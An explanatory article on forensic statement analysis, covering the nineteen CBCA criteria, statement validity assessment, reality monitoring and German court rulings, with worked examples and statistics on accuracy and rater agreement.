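# Forensic statement analysis and whether it applies to text written by machines

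## What is statement analysis, and what does it claim to detect?

Forensic statement analysis is a group of methods for judging whether an account is true by examining its content, including how much detail it contains, what kinds, and whether the details could be checked. Psychologists and police officers use it on the testimony of witnesses, alleged victims and suspects. It matters most when one person accuses another, the accused denies it, and there is no other evidence, as is common in child sexual abuse cases. Analysts study the words, usually in a transcript, and not the speaker's face, voice or pulse. A content cue is any feature of the words that analysts use to judge truthfulness.

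Suppose two employees arrive an hour late and both blame a bus that broke down. Only one of them was on it.

> "We stopped just past the swimming pool and I thought it was the lights. The driver got out to look at the back wheel. No, he rang someone first, then he got out. The woman next to me had a birthday cake on her knees and kept asking me if it was melting. In the end we walked. I couldn't tell you when I got in, but Priya had already opened the shop."

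> "I took the bus as usual, but on the way it broke down. The driver said there was a problem with the engine and we had to wait for another one. It took ages and everybody was annoyed. When the next bus finally came I got on and came straight here."

An analyst would notice that the first speaker misread the stop before understanding it, corrected the order of events without prompting, admitted not knowing the time, and mentioned a cake that has nothing to do with being late. The account also names a place and a person, so the employer could ask Priya. The second account runs in strict order, and a listener could have supplied almost all of it from a general knowledge of buses. The analyst would therefore pick the first as the one drawn from experience, but this inference is unreliable in both directions. A passenger who tends to say little might tell the plain version truthfully, and somebody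 who sat on a broken-down bus last month could retell that whole episode as if it had happened this morning.

### From suggestible witnesses to nineteen criteria

Around 1903 or 1904, the German psychologist William Stern gave a court an opinion on the depositions of an adolescent boy in a case of alleged sexual abuse. According to Sporer's *A Brief History of the Psychology of Testimony* (1982), Stern was probably the first psychologist to testify as an expert on such a question. He compared the boy's successive statements and concluded, without suggesting that the boy had lied, that the later ones were more likely a product of suggestive questioning than of recollection. Stern's experiments also showed that even honest people usually made mistakes when they studied a picture and then described it from memory.

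Lawyers were interested in this research but considered assessing witnesses their own job, and courts were slow to involve psychologists. In 1954 the West German Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) ruled that courts could call psychiatrists or psychologists to assess the credibility of statements in child sexual abuse cases. Accounts differ on how much this ruling changed. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, dates the rule to 1955 and describes it as a requirement that psychologists examine all child complainants in contested cases. Sporer describes a more gradual change, in which higher courts came to require experts for young witnesses in the 1930s and 1940s and for adults in the 1950s.

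Experts now had many statements to judge, and several drew up lists of telling features from their own casework. In 1967 one of them, Udo Undeutsch, proposed the general claim behind such lists, now known as the Undeutsch hypothesis, that accounts of experienced events differ in content and quality from invented ones. *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016) explains the reasoning: a person who lived through an event can simply recall it, so their account has more detail and more links to outside events than an invented one.

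In that bare form, the claim is hard to test. It isn't derived from a theory of memory, and it doesn't set limits, such as how old the speaker must be or how long the statement must be. The psychologist Günter Köhnken later explained some of the psychology behind it. He argued that lying takes effort because a liar has to invent a story, remember it, perhaps repeat it months later, extend it on the spot when asked an unexpected question, and remember the extension too. In his account, liars also worry more than honest people about seeming honest, so they leave out whatever they think sounds suspicious, such as a gap in memory.

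Köhnken and Max Steller combined the lists of Undeutsch and other experts into nineteen criteria, which they published in English in the late 1980s. The criteria came from experts' practice, and most of the theory came afterwards. That experience gives the criteria less support than it may seem to, because an expert who finds a statement credible seldom learns for certain whether it was true.

### Four methods and three questions

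In criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), an analyst checks a transcript for those nineteen features. CBCA is one part of statement validity assessment (SVA), which also covers the case file, the interview and other possible explanations for the statement. When reality monitoring (RM) is used to detect lies, the analyst looks for sights, sounds, places and times, because memories of real events should contain more of these details than memories of imagined ones. In the verifiability approach (VA), the analyst counts the details that an investigator could check, on the assumption that liars avoid giving them. Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) is a commercial method, taught to police, for looking for supposed signs of deception in written statements.

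SVA, SCAN and RM have largely different users. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) report in *Verbal Lie Detection* that criminal courts in several Western European countries accept SVA verdicts as evidence, and that police, military and secret services across the world use SCAN. They add that RM is popular with researchers but, to their knowledge, is not used in practice.

People often say of all these methods that they tell truths from lies. That description covers three separate questions, and the answers can come apart:

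| Case | Did the event happen? | Did the speaker experience it? | Does the speaker mean to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger describes the breakdown honestly | Yes | Yes | No |
| An employee who overslept invents a breakdown | No | No | Yes |
| An employee tells a colleague's breakdown as their own | Yes | No | Yes |
| A passenger moves last month's breakdown to today | Not today | Not today | Yes |
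| A witness sincerely remembers something that never took place | No | No | No |

A lie here means a statement that someone makes to mislead while believing it is false. The witness in the last row has a sincere false memory, and so is not lying. Stern thought the boy's later depositions were roughly of this kind.

In BGH (1999), a German judgment that set minimum standards for credibility reports, the court held that the expert must assess whether statements about a particular event correspond to something the witness really experienced, not whether the witness is generally honest. The case shows why the distinction matters. A trial court had convicted a man of abusing his adopted daughter after a psychologist found the fourteen-year-old's account credible. The psychologist had considered deliberate false accusation and outside suggestion, but not the possibility that the girl, who had told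 her story several times to different adults about events from years earlier, might have filled gaps in her memory in good faith and so accused him of more than he had done. The BGH overturned the conviction because the trial court had refused a second expert without answering the defence's criticisms of the first.

CBCA claims to assess whether the speaker lived through the event. The presence of the features is evidence that they did, but their absence proves little, because fear, poor memory or a very simple event can also produce a thin account. The BGH added that the criteria cannot separate a true statement from a suggested one, since a person who believes the suggestion doesn't need to invent a story or manage how they come across.

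RM began with the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, who asked how people tell which of their own memories came from perception and which from imagination. Lie detection researchers turned this into a test of other people's statements by assuming that a lie is a report of an imagined event. The assumption fails for many lies. Vrij and colleagues point out that liars more often tell embedded lies, which place a false element in a largely true account, so they did see and hear most of what they describe.

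VA addresses the intention to deceive, because it predicts what a person who fears exposure will leave out. SCAN also claims to detect deception, although its users have never explained why liars and honest people should differ on its criteria. None of the four methods can establish from the words alone whether the event happened. An investigator who follows up the checkable details may find out, but the evidence is then the bus company's log or Priya's answer rather than the statement. Asking whether a statement comes from experience assumes someone who could have been there, so the question is hard to apply to text from a language model, a system trained to continue and answer text.

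### Why researchers turned from behaviour to content

People without special training are poor judges of lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges and found that 54% of judgments were correct, where guessing would give 50%. The judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. They leaned towards calling statements true, a tendency researchers call truth bias.

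Three years earlier, Bella DePaulo and colleagues had reviewed research on 158 cues to deception and found a median effect size of only d = 0.10, so looking for different signs may not have helped the judges much.

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If true accounts average 12 points on some scale, invented accounts average 10, and both groups have a standard deviation of 4, then d = (12 − 10)/4 = 0.5. Some studies report g, which is nearly the same but includes a correction for small samples.

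Two conversions make d easier to picture. Both assume that the two groups' scores follow normal, bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and both use Φ, the function that gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

If we draw one true and one invented account at random, the true account's score minus the invented account's score averages d, in units of the scores' standard deviation. This difference has a standard deviation of √2 in the same units, because the variances of two independent scores add. The true account therefore outscores the invented one with probability Φ(d/√2).

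When an analyst uses a cut-off to sort accounts one at a time, with equal numbers of true and invented ones, the best cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, d/2 from each. A share Φ(d/2) of the true accounts falls above it and the same share of the invented accounts falls below it, so Φ(d/2) is the best accuracy anyone can reach with that score.

| Effect size | Chance that a random true account outscores a random invented one | Best accuracy with equal numbers |
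|---|---|---|
| d = 0.10 | Φ(0.07) = 53% | Φ(0.05) = 52% |
| d = 0.5 | Φ(0.35) = 64% | Φ(0.25) = 60% |
| d = 1.0 | Φ(0.71) = 76% | Φ(0.50) = 69% |

With 100 true and 100 invented accounts and d = 0.5, the cut-off would misjudge about 40 of each. Even at d = 1.0, which psychologists regard as a large effect, it would misjudge about 31 of each. Accusations are riskier still when most accounts are true. If 90 accounts are true and 10 invented, the same cut-off at d = 1.0 would put about 35 on the "invented" side, and 28 of those would be true. Bond and DePaulo's 54% is the accuracy that ideal use of a cue with d = 0.2 would achieve.

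A typical cue from the 2003 review therefore improves accuracy by about two percentage points over a coin toss. That was a good reason to give up on behavioural cues, but it was much weaker evidence against content cues, since the review included only a handful of studies of them. German experts had already been reading transcripts for decades, and other researchers now had reason to do the same.

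Counting single words was not much better. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, in which self-references, negative emotion words and variety of vocabulary had no relation to lying, with effect sizes between −0.18 and 0.14. CBCA and RM instead combine many cues into one judgment. In 1999 the BGH gave the statistical argument for this, which is that each criterion alone does little better than chance, but their errors partly cancel when an expert considers them together. If the cues are independent and equally strong, the effect size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so nine cues of d = 0.10 would give a total of d = 0.30. The true gain is smaller because real cues overlap, since a long and lively account tends to score on many of them at once.

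There is disagreement about how much the turn to content has achieved. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a simulation study, argues that publication bias and small samples may have greatly inflated many published effects of deception cues. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, say researchers agree that nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue that people can detect. They would prefer interviewers to look for contradictions between a statement and other evidence. According to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, most practitioners have not yet moved from behaviour to words.

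### Ground truth and agreement between raters

Every effect size in this field depends on someone having correctly sorted the accounts into true and false. Ground truth is what really happened, established independently of the statement being tested. In a laboratory, experimenters can put some participants through an event and only describe it to others, so they know who is inventing an account. Asking people for one true and one false story from their own past is easier, but researchers must then trust them about which is which unless someone else, such as a parent, can confirm it. In real cases, the evidence ranges from a video that the offender recorded, which is strong, to a confession, which Oberlader and colleagues consider weaker. They also warn that a statement based on a suggested memory can be classified as either true or false.

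Inter-rater agreement is how closely people's scores match when they code the same transcript independently. Low agreement limits accuracy, because coders who reach opposite verdicts on one account cannot both be right, but high agreement does not make a cue valid, since two coders could agree perfectly on the number of commas. Some cues are easier to code than others. Under RM, coders can count almost any perception that a speaker reports as a sensory detail. CBCA's criteria include "accounts of subjective mental state", and coders may well differ over whether "I thought it was the lights" is one. Oberlader and colleagues suggest that details that are so easy to count could be less specific to real experience.

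## How does an expert assess a statement with the nineteen criteria?

In statement validity assessment (SVA), an expert starts with the case file, scores the statement on the nineteen criteria partway through, and ends with an opinion on whether the statement comes from experience. Experts developed the procedure for children who reported sexual abuse and only later tried it on adults and other crimes, but this section uses an invented street robbery as its example. A bakery worker tells the police that a man with a knife stole her bag behind the town library. The police have arrested a suspect near the station, but the suspect denies the robbery and nobody has found the bag.

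### From the case file to the transcript

The expert first reads the file and lists the reasons the statement could be untrue. *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) in Statement Credibility Assessment* (Godoy-Cervera and Higueras, 2005) lists five that the psychologists Raskin and Esplin proposed for children's allegations. The child may describe real abuse but name the wrong person, or may have added untrue details to a real event. Someone may have pressed the child into a false account. The child may be lying out of self-interest or to help someone else, or may be reporting a fantasy because of psychological problems.

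The BGH asks experts to test only the explanations that look realistic given what the investigation has found. If the file showed that the bakery worker's sister had reported a theft at the same spot in March, the expert would have to consider whether the bakery worker was describing her sister's experience as her own.

With this list in mind, the expert interviews the witness. According to Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, the witness should first talk freely and at some length, ideally telling the story for the first time. The expert then asks open questions about things the witness has already mentioned, such as "You said he had a knife. Tell me more about that." The expert should avoid questions that offer a choice ("Was the knife long or short?") or introduce something new ("Were you afraid he would stab you?"), because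 the analyst might later mistake a detail the interviewer supplied for the witness's own memory.

The expert records the whole conversation and produces a transcript of both the questions and the answers. According to the BGH, nobody can properly analyse a statement about complicated events without a usable recording, and the expert must keep the material at least until the judgment is final.

### Scoring the transcript

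The bakery worker's free report might read like this:

> "I'd finished the late shift at the bakery and I was cutting behind the library, because the front path was flooded. A man asked me for a lighter. I said I didn't smoke and he said, 'Good for you,' and grabbed my bag. I hung on, which was stupid. Then the strap snapped and he sat down in a puddle. I nearly laughed. He got up and ran off towards the station. No, he had a knife out before that, before the strap went, because I was worried about my fingers. He had a carrier bag with him, all lined with kitchen foil, as if he'd been carrying a roast chicken. I couldn't tell you what colour his jacket was. My sister had her phone snatched at the same spot in March, so I should have known better than to go that way."

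The analyst scores each criterion 0 if it is absent, 1 if present and 2 if strongly present. Some researchers use only 0 and 1. One analyst might score the account as follows.

| Criterion | What the analyst looks for | In the robbery account | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General characteristics* | | | |
| 1. Logical structure | Parts that fit together without contradiction | The knife, the strap and the fall make sense once she has put them in order | 2 |
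| 2. Unstructured production | Jumps back and forth in the telling | The knife and the foil come up after the man has run off | 1 |
| 3. Quantity of details | Many places, times, people, objects and actions | Plenty about the struggle, little about the man | 1 |
| *Specific contents* | | | |
| 4. Contextual embedding | Links to a time, a place or a daily routine | The late shift and the flooded path | 2 |
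| 5. Descriptions of interactions | Actions and the reactions they cause | He grabs, she hangs on, he falls | 2 |
| 6. Reproduction of conversation | Speech quoted word for word | "Good for you" | 1 |
| 7. Unexpected complications | Something that interrupts the event or goes wrong | The strap snaps and he lands in a puddle | 2 |
| *Peculiarities of content* | | | |
| 8. Unusual details | Odd but possible details | The carrier bag lined with foil | 1 |
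| 9. Superfluous details | Details that the accusation does not need | None apart from the foil | 0 |
| 10. Accurately reported details misunderstood | Something the speaker describes correctly without knowing what it means | She thinks of roast chicken, but shoplifters line bags with foil to get past shop alarms | 2 |
| 11. Related external associations | Related events outside the incident | The sister's phone | 1 |
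| 12. Accounts of subjective mental state | The speaker's own thoughts and feelings | "I nearly laughed", and the worry about her fingers | 2 |
| 13. Attribution of the accused's mental state | What the speaker thinks the accused felt or wanted | None | 0 |
| *Motivation-related contents* | | | |
| 14. Spontaneous corrections | Corrections that nobody asked for | "No, he had a knife out before that" | 1 |
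| 15. Admitting lack of memory | Gaps that the speaker concedes | The colour of the jacket | 1 |
| 16. Raising doubts about one's own testimony | Remarks that the story may be wrong or sounds unlikely | None | 0 |
| 17. Self-deprecation | Criticism of the speaker's own conduct | "Which was stupid" and "I should have known better" | 2 |
| 18. Pardoning the accused | Excuses for the accused | None | 0 |
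| *Offence-specific elements* | | | |
| 19. Details characteristic of the offence | Features that specialists know from such crimes | He asks for a lighter to get close to her | 1 |

### Why these features should come from experience

According to the BGH, a liar builds a story from general knowledge. For a robbery, that knowledge includes a man, a knife, a bag and an escape, but not a robber who sits down in a puddle. Complications, chains of action and reaction, and ties to a particular place, such as a flooded path, are therefore hard to invent, which is why the criteria include these specific contents.

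The peculiarities of content make an account more concrete and vivid, so they should be hard to invent. Misunderstood details are probably the hardest to invent. To make up the detail about the foil, a liar would have to know what shoplifters use it for and then work out how someone who didn't know would explain it. This criterion suits children's accounts especially well, because a young child may accurately describe a sexual act without understanding it.

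The general characteristics concern the statement as a whole. The first two, logical structure and telling events out of order, make most sense as a pair. Most accounts have a logical structure, so it does little by itself to separate true accounts from invented ones. Someone inventing a story will find it easiest to tell it in order, because jumping about makes contradictions more likely. An account that jumps about and still fits together is therefore better evidence of truth than one that is merely coherent.

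The motivation-related contents rest on a different argument because they are easy to invent. Anyone can say "I don't remember the jacket". They should still be rarer in lies because, as Köhnken argued, liars leave out what they think sounds suspicious, which may include memory gaps, corrections and self-criticism. The argument fails for a liar who thinks a small memory gap sounds honest or who has read a list of the criteria.

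The last criterion is based on the assumption that liars follow popular ideas about a crime, while true accounts match what specialists know about it. It was written for sexual abuse cases, and Hauch notes that most researchers drop it when they study other events. She suggests asking experts on each kind of event about its typical features.

### What the score leaves open

The bakery worker's account scores 22 out of a possible 38, with fifteen criteria present. There is no accepted number at which a statement becomes credible, and no agreement on how much weight each criterion deserves, such as whether one misunderstood detail should count for as much as a line of quoted speech. The BGH calls it methodologically impermissible to judge a statement by whether it reaches a threshold.

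Landry and Brigham proposed in 1992 that a statement should be classified as true if it meets at least five criteria. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras report that when Ruby and Brigham applied this rule in 1998, it correctly classified 89% of the true accounts but also classified 92% of the false ones as true. With equal numbers of true and false accounts, the rule would be correct (89 + 8)/2 = 48.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Requiring six or seven criteria caught more false accounts but also rejected more true ones.

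A threshold is also hard to justify because the number of criteria in an account depends on more than whether it is true. In a study by Santtila and colleagues, 68 children aged between 7 and 14 each described one real and one false experience. Their age, their verbal ability and the interviewer's emotional style all influenced how many criteria appeared, whether or not the account was true. Different criteria also appeared at different ages. A fluent thirteen-year-old who is lying may therefore meet more criteria than an honest seven-year-old. In 1999 the BGH considered it entirely unresolved how far the value of the criteria varies with age.

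Pezdek and colleagues found more criteria in children's accounts of familiar events than of unfamiliar ones. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues varied both familiarity and truth with 94 children and found that familiarity had the stronger influence on the scores. Both teams concluded that CBCA, in its current form, is of limited use for judging children's statements. The influence of familiarity is a serious problem in abuse cases, because a child who has been abused before can draw on that experience to make a convincing false accusation against someone else. There may also be cultural differences, as Ruby and Brigham found that different criteria predicted truth for Black and for white speakers.

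The bakery worker might have the same advantage. She earns a point for an external association by mentioning her sister's phone, but she also reveals where she could have found material for a false story. The score doesn't help establish whether the arrested man is the robber either, because she could have lived through the robbery and still pick out the wrong person.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. The absence of a rare feature is weak evidence of lying. Suppose misunderstood details appear in 10% of true accounts and 2% of invented ones. Finding one multiplies the odds that the account is true by 10/2 = 5, while finding none barely lowers them, multiplying them by 90/98, or about 0.92. The absence of a common feature, such as a good quantity of detail, would be more informative if everyone were equally talkative, observant and calm, but people differ, so it is also weak evidence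 of lying.

### The validity checklist and the conclusion

The expert now has a scored transcript and a list of rival explanations. The validity checklist brings them together with what else is known about the case. Godoy-Cervera and Higueras divide it into four groups of questions:

- *The witness.* Do the language and emotion suit the person and the event, and how open is this person to suggestion?
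- *The interview.* Did the interviewer ask leading questions or put the witness under pressure?
- *Motives.* Does the witness have a reason to accuse this person falsely, or is somebody else pushing for the accusation? How did the statement first come about?
- *The investigation.* Does the statement agree with the witness's earlier statements, the medical reports and the other findings?

None of the answers automatically decides the matter. The BGH warns that a motive for a false accusation does not prove that the accusation is false, and that contradictions between two interviews may reflect uncertain memory. It also expects the expert to ask whether this witness could have produced a statement of this quality without experiencing the event, either by inventing it or by adapting a similar experience. The answer depends on the witness's intelligence, command of language and knowledge of the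 subject, so in a sexual abuse case the expert usually needs to find out what the witness already knew about sex.

One tool for this is the fantasy test, in which the expert asks the witness to make up a story and compares it with the accusation. If the bakery worker's invented story is flat and orderly, her robbery account becomes harder to explain as invention. If the invented story is just as lively, the 22 points are much weaker evidence that she experienced the robbery. Comparing the witness with herself accounts for some of the differences in age and fluency that make a general threshold unreliable. The test cannot rule out suggestion, because someone who is bad at making up stories can still absorb a false one from others.

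Experts can also compare different parts of the same statement. Hauch gives the example of the German weather presenter Jörg Kachelmann, who was acquitted of rape in 2011. According to Hauch, two psychologists assessed his accuser's statement, and both concluded that it was probably not based on real experience. One reason reported in the press was that she described the alleged attack in less detail than other parts of her account. This is better evidence than a low score alone, because those other parts show how much detail she could give. It is still not proof, since fear or a gap in memory could affect only the worst moments.

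At the end, the expert may place the statement in one of five categories: credible, probably credible, indeterminate, probably not credible or not credible. No formula converts the scores and the checklist into a category. The BGH therefore requires the report to name the hypotheses, explain which method the expert used to test each one and keep the data separate from the interpretation, so that other experts can check the reasoning. The court then makes its own decision.

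### Assuming that the statement is untrue

Under the 1999 ruling, a German expert must start by assuming that the statement is untrue, which the BGH called the null hypothesis. The expert then works out how an untrue statement could have arisen in this case and looks for facts that conflict with each explanation. The expert accepts that the statement is true only when the null hypothesis no longer fits the facts.

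For the bakery worker, the expert might first test whether she invented the account or borrowed it from her sister. A poor result on the fantasy test would count against invention. If the sister lost her phone to a cyclist who never stopped, the bakery worker could not have taken the conversation, the knife or the foil from her sister's experience. If both explanations fail and no other realistic one remains, the expert concludes that the account comes from experience. If the sister's robbery turns out to have involved a lighter, a knife and a puddle, borrowing remains possible and the expert cannot reject the null hypothesis. The bakery worker may still be telling the truth, because the same robber may have robbed both sisters and had the same mishap each time.

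Critics in Germany have recently attacked this standard. The *Expertise Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, which the child psychiatrist Jörg Fegert and colleagues wrote for Germany's Independent Commissioner for Child Sexual Abuse Issues, calls the 1999 ruling a turning point that remains the foundation of the case law. They have since developed their criticism in two articles. Fegert, Sachser and colleagues (2024), in *Wissenschaftstheoretische Missverständnisse des BGH in Strafsachen*, report that people who say they were abused feel disbelieved from the outset. They also consider the assumption bad philosophy of science. If it means that every statement is false until enough facts support it, a single true statement that remains in some doubt refutes it, and there are obviously many such statements.

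This second objection works only if the null hypothesis is a claim about the world. The ruling uses it as a starting point for an inquiry, which can be useful without being true. But the objection does apply to any court that treats an expert's failure to rule out that a statement is untrue as a finding that it is untrue.

Renate Volbert, who had co-written one of the expert opinions behind the ruling, defended the method with eight colleagues in 2025. Fegert, Gerke and colleagues (2025) summarise the defence in their reply, *Der Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) ging bei der Bewertung der Treffsicherheit der Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*. Volbert's group cites the BGH's 2000 clarification that the hypotheses are purely mental steps in a test. They also argue that the method suits the presumption of innocence because it aims to avoid accepting a false accusation as true. However, they agree that the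 term "null hypothesis" can raise false expectations and distress witnesses, and that experts can explain the procedure to witnesses without it.

Fegert and colleagues would drop the term. They prefer to ask, as Volbert herself did in 1995, whether this child, with these abilities, in these interviews and under these possible influences, could have made this statement without a real experience behind it. This wording is kinder and more precise, but if the answer is "yes, possibly", the expert still cannot confirm that the statement comes from experience.

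In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence is a good reason to tolerate a standard that misses many true accusations, because an innocent person might otherwise go to prison. Fegert and colleagues object that the presumption applies to the verdict and not to each piece of evidence, which judges are free to weigh. They add that the method has spread beyond criminal law, for instance to claims for state compensation by victims of violence. Nobody faces punishment in those cases, so the presumption of innocence is a much weaker reason to use the standard.

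The BGH argues that the errors of many weak criteria partly cancel. The critics' best technical point is that this may be true when an analyst combines nineteen scores, but not when the expert tests rival explanations, because one explanation the expert cannot rule out is enough to prevent a positive finding, however strong the other evidence is. Good combined scores can therefore make pure invention less plausible, but they cannot offset a real possibility of suggestion.

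### Would a second expert agree?

Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2017), in *Can credibility criteria be assessed reliably?*, pooled 82 tests of inter-rater agreement on the criteria. In an earlier version of the analysis, published in Hauch's dissertation, agreement averaged about 0.70 across the criteria, measured as a correlation where 1 means raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Raters agreed well on reproduction of conversation, which has a simple definition. They agreed least on unstructured production, at 0.46, and next least on superfluous details. Another research team attributed the difficulty with superfluous details to how hard they are to distinguish from unusual ones. For example, a second analyst could easily score the robber's foil-lined bag under criterion 9 instead of criterion 8.

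Agreement looks weaker on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts read 100 transcripts and each finds a rare criterion in ten of them, but only five of those transcripts are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 where neither found it, so their raw agreement is 90%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The average kappa in Hauch's analysis was 0.45, which researchers usually call moderate. She considers higher values desirable for forensic use. Kappa tends to be low for very rare or very common features, so it may somewhat understate the raters' reliability.

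Raters' total scores agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.90, but this figure is misleading. If one rater finds criteria 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and another finds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, both reach a total of five despite having found none of the same criteria. Hauch and colleagues advise against using total scores.

Training seems to help raters agree on some criteria, though not consistently. More thorough training was associated with better agreement on ten of the nineteen criteria and worse agreement on four. In the studies that reported how long training lasted, half the programmes took less than nine hours.

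These results come from easier conditions than those in a court case. The raters all receive the same transcript, whereas two court experts may hold separate interviews and obtain different statements. The raters also score only the criteria, while experts must then weigh motives, abilities and the history of the statement. Hauch writes that it is still largely unknown how much the criteria contribute to experts' final opinions. Good agreement on the criteria therefore doesn't show that two experts would reach the same conclusion.

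Perhaps the most important difference is that the raters did not know which statements were true. SVA requires the expert to read the case file, which may affect how they read the transcript. In the 1999 case, the first expert had taken the results of a gynaecological examination into account. The BGH accepted this in principle, as long as the facts were also part of the trial. But an expert who has seen an incriminating medical report may be more likely to find an "unusual detail" in an ambiguous sentence, and the score will then look like independent support for the report.

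An expert's initial expectation can have a similar effect. One of the opinions written for the BGH, by the psychologists Fiedler and Schmid, cited experiments in which people were more likely to judge the same statements false when they were testing for a lie than when they were testing for truth. Fegert and colleagues quote this passage to argue against the null hypothesis. The finding would count equally against starting from the assumption that the witness is truthful. Having a second analyst score the transcript without seeing the file could show how much the first analyst's scores depend on the file.

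## How are memories of real events supposed to differ from imagined ones?

Reality monitoring (RM) began with Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye's 1981 theory about people's own memories, unlike the nineteen criteria. Johnson describes the puzzle behind it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*. People use general knowledge to make sense of what they see, so they risk adding things that were never there, yet their memories don't usually turn into fantasy.

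### How people judge their own memories

Simons, Garrison and Johnson explain in *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring* that memories carry no label of where they came from, so a person has to infer the source from what the memory is like. For example, a woman on a train might wonder whether she locked her front door that morning or only meant to. If she remembers the key sticking and the cold of the handle, she probably locked it. If she remembers only telling herself not to forget, she may not have.

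In Johnson and Raye's account, perceiving an event leaves a memory with more sights, sounds and details of where and when it happened. Imagining an event takes mental work, so the memory holds more traces of that work, which they called cognitive operations. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, stress that these are only average differences. A vivid daydream can leave more detail than a dull commute, and people sometimes mistake imagined events for real ones or real events for imagined ones.

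It follows that people should make more mistakes when an imagined event closely resembles a real one. To test this, Johnson and colleagues had 24 students listen to an assistant say some words and imagine hearing others. Some students imagined the words in their own voice, some in the assistant's and some in another person's. A few minutes later, they took a surprise memory test.

The three groups were about equally good at recognising which words had come up, but differed in how well they knew where the words had come from. Students who had used their own voice got the origin right for 89% of the words they recognised, compared with 78% for those who had imagined another person's voice and 62% for those who had imagined the assistant's. Guessing would give 50%. The groups had only seven to nine students each, but a second experiment with 15 women and a taped voice produced the same pattern.

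Johnson's group had found something similar with pictures in 1979. The more often people imagined a picture, the more often they later thought they had seen it, and people with strong visual imagery had more trouble telling the two apart. Both sets of experiments support the idea that people rely on sensory detail, but they don't show whether traces of thinking also help.

### From one's own memories to other people's statements

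The woman on the train can examine her whole memory, but an analyst sees only what a speaker puts into words. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, tested whether the differences also appear in written descriptions. They showed students slides of a traffic accident. Some saw a yield sign, while others saw no sign but later answered a question that mentioned one. Of the 85 students in the second group, 21 then said they had seen the sign.

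The researchers compared these 21 descriptions with those of students who had seen the sign. The sign's colour, size or shape appeared in 41% of the real descriptions and 19% of the suggested ones. Thoughts, such as what the student had been paying attention to, appeared in 3% of the real descriptions and 29% of the suggested ones. Both groups were about equally likely to say where the sign stood, perhaps because the misleading question mentioned that the car stopped at it.

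Readers could make only limited use of these differences. Sixteen untrained judges sorted the descriptions with about 60% accuracy. In a later experiment, telling judges what to look for raised their accuracy on suggested descriptions from 50% to 60% and left it at 63% on real ones. With a new set of descriptions, the same hints raised accuracy only from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

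The students who described a sign they had never seen believed what they wrote. In 1992 María Alonso-Quecuty applied similar criteria to deliberate lies, which assumes that liars describe something they have imagined. But liars also know their account is false, so they can add a cold door handle to sound convincing, whereas the woman on the train has no reason to fool herself.

### The criteria and how analysts score them

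Reality monitoring (RM) has no standard list of criteria. Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, trace the various lists back to a 39-item questionnaire that Johnson's group wrote for people rating their own memories. Sporer and Küpper later grouped the items into eight criteria, using ratings from only 100 people. One of the eight, realism, was at first based on a single item. Vrij and colleagues use four criteria: things seen, things heard, places and times.

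Analysts can note whether each criterion is present, rate it on a scale, or count examples of it, often relative to the length of the account. In *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues (2025) had judges rate all eight criteria from 1 to 7. The total is the sum of seven ratings minus the rating for cognitive operations. It ranges from 0 to 48, and a higher total suggests a real experience. As with CBCA, there is no accepted cut-off.

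Cognitive operations are hard to score. The bakery worker in the earlier example said she was worried about her fingers when the robber had a knife. Under CBCA, this counts in her favour as an account of her mental state, but an RM coder might count it against her as a sign of thinking. Johnson and Raye's theory concerns the mental work that creates an imagined memory, not the thoughts someone had during a real event, but a transcript doesn't always show which is which.

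### What the pooled studies found

Gancedo and colleagues combined 251 effect sizes from 40 studies, almost all from laboratories. The total score separated accounts of perceived events from those of imagined ones with d = 0.54. With equal numbers of each, the best cut-off would classify about 61% of accounts correctly. The review's error rate of 29% counts only the imagined accounts that score above the average real one. A cut-off at that average would also reject half of the real accounts.

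In the table, a positive d means real accounts scored higher. The last column shows the review's estimate of the range containing 80% of the true effects, since a criterion may work better in some settings than in others.

| Criterion | What the analyst looks for | Average d | Range for 80% of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A vivid account instead of a vague one | 0.36 | −0.80 to 1.59 |
| Sensory information | Things the speaker saw, heard, smelled or felt | 0.36 | −0.46 to 1.25 |
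| Spatial information | Places, and where people and objects were | 0.25 | −0.59 to 1.15 |
| Time information | Dates, times of day, order and duration | 0.51 | 0.03 to 1.10 |
| Affective information | Feelings | 0.02 | −0.79 to 0.84 |
| Reconstructability | Enough information to piece the event together | 0.44 | −0.05 to 1.02 |
| Realism | A story that is plausible and makes sense | 0.42 | −0.46 to 1.39 |
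| Cognitive operations | Signs of thinking and reasoning | −0.11 | −0.93 to 0.70 |

Time information is the only criterion whose range stays above zero. In some settings, any of the others could show the opposite of the expected difference.

Even some of the averages are less certain than they look. Gancedo and colleagues report that every criterion except affective information has a statistically significant effect, but their confidence intervals are based on the number of participants and don't account for how much the studies disagree. A common way to account for this disagreement is to divide the standard deviation of the studies' results by the square root of the number of results. For cognitive operations, this gives a standard error of 0.612/√33 = 0.107. The 95% interval is then −0.107 ± 1.96 × 0.107, or about −0.32 to 0.10, which includes zero.

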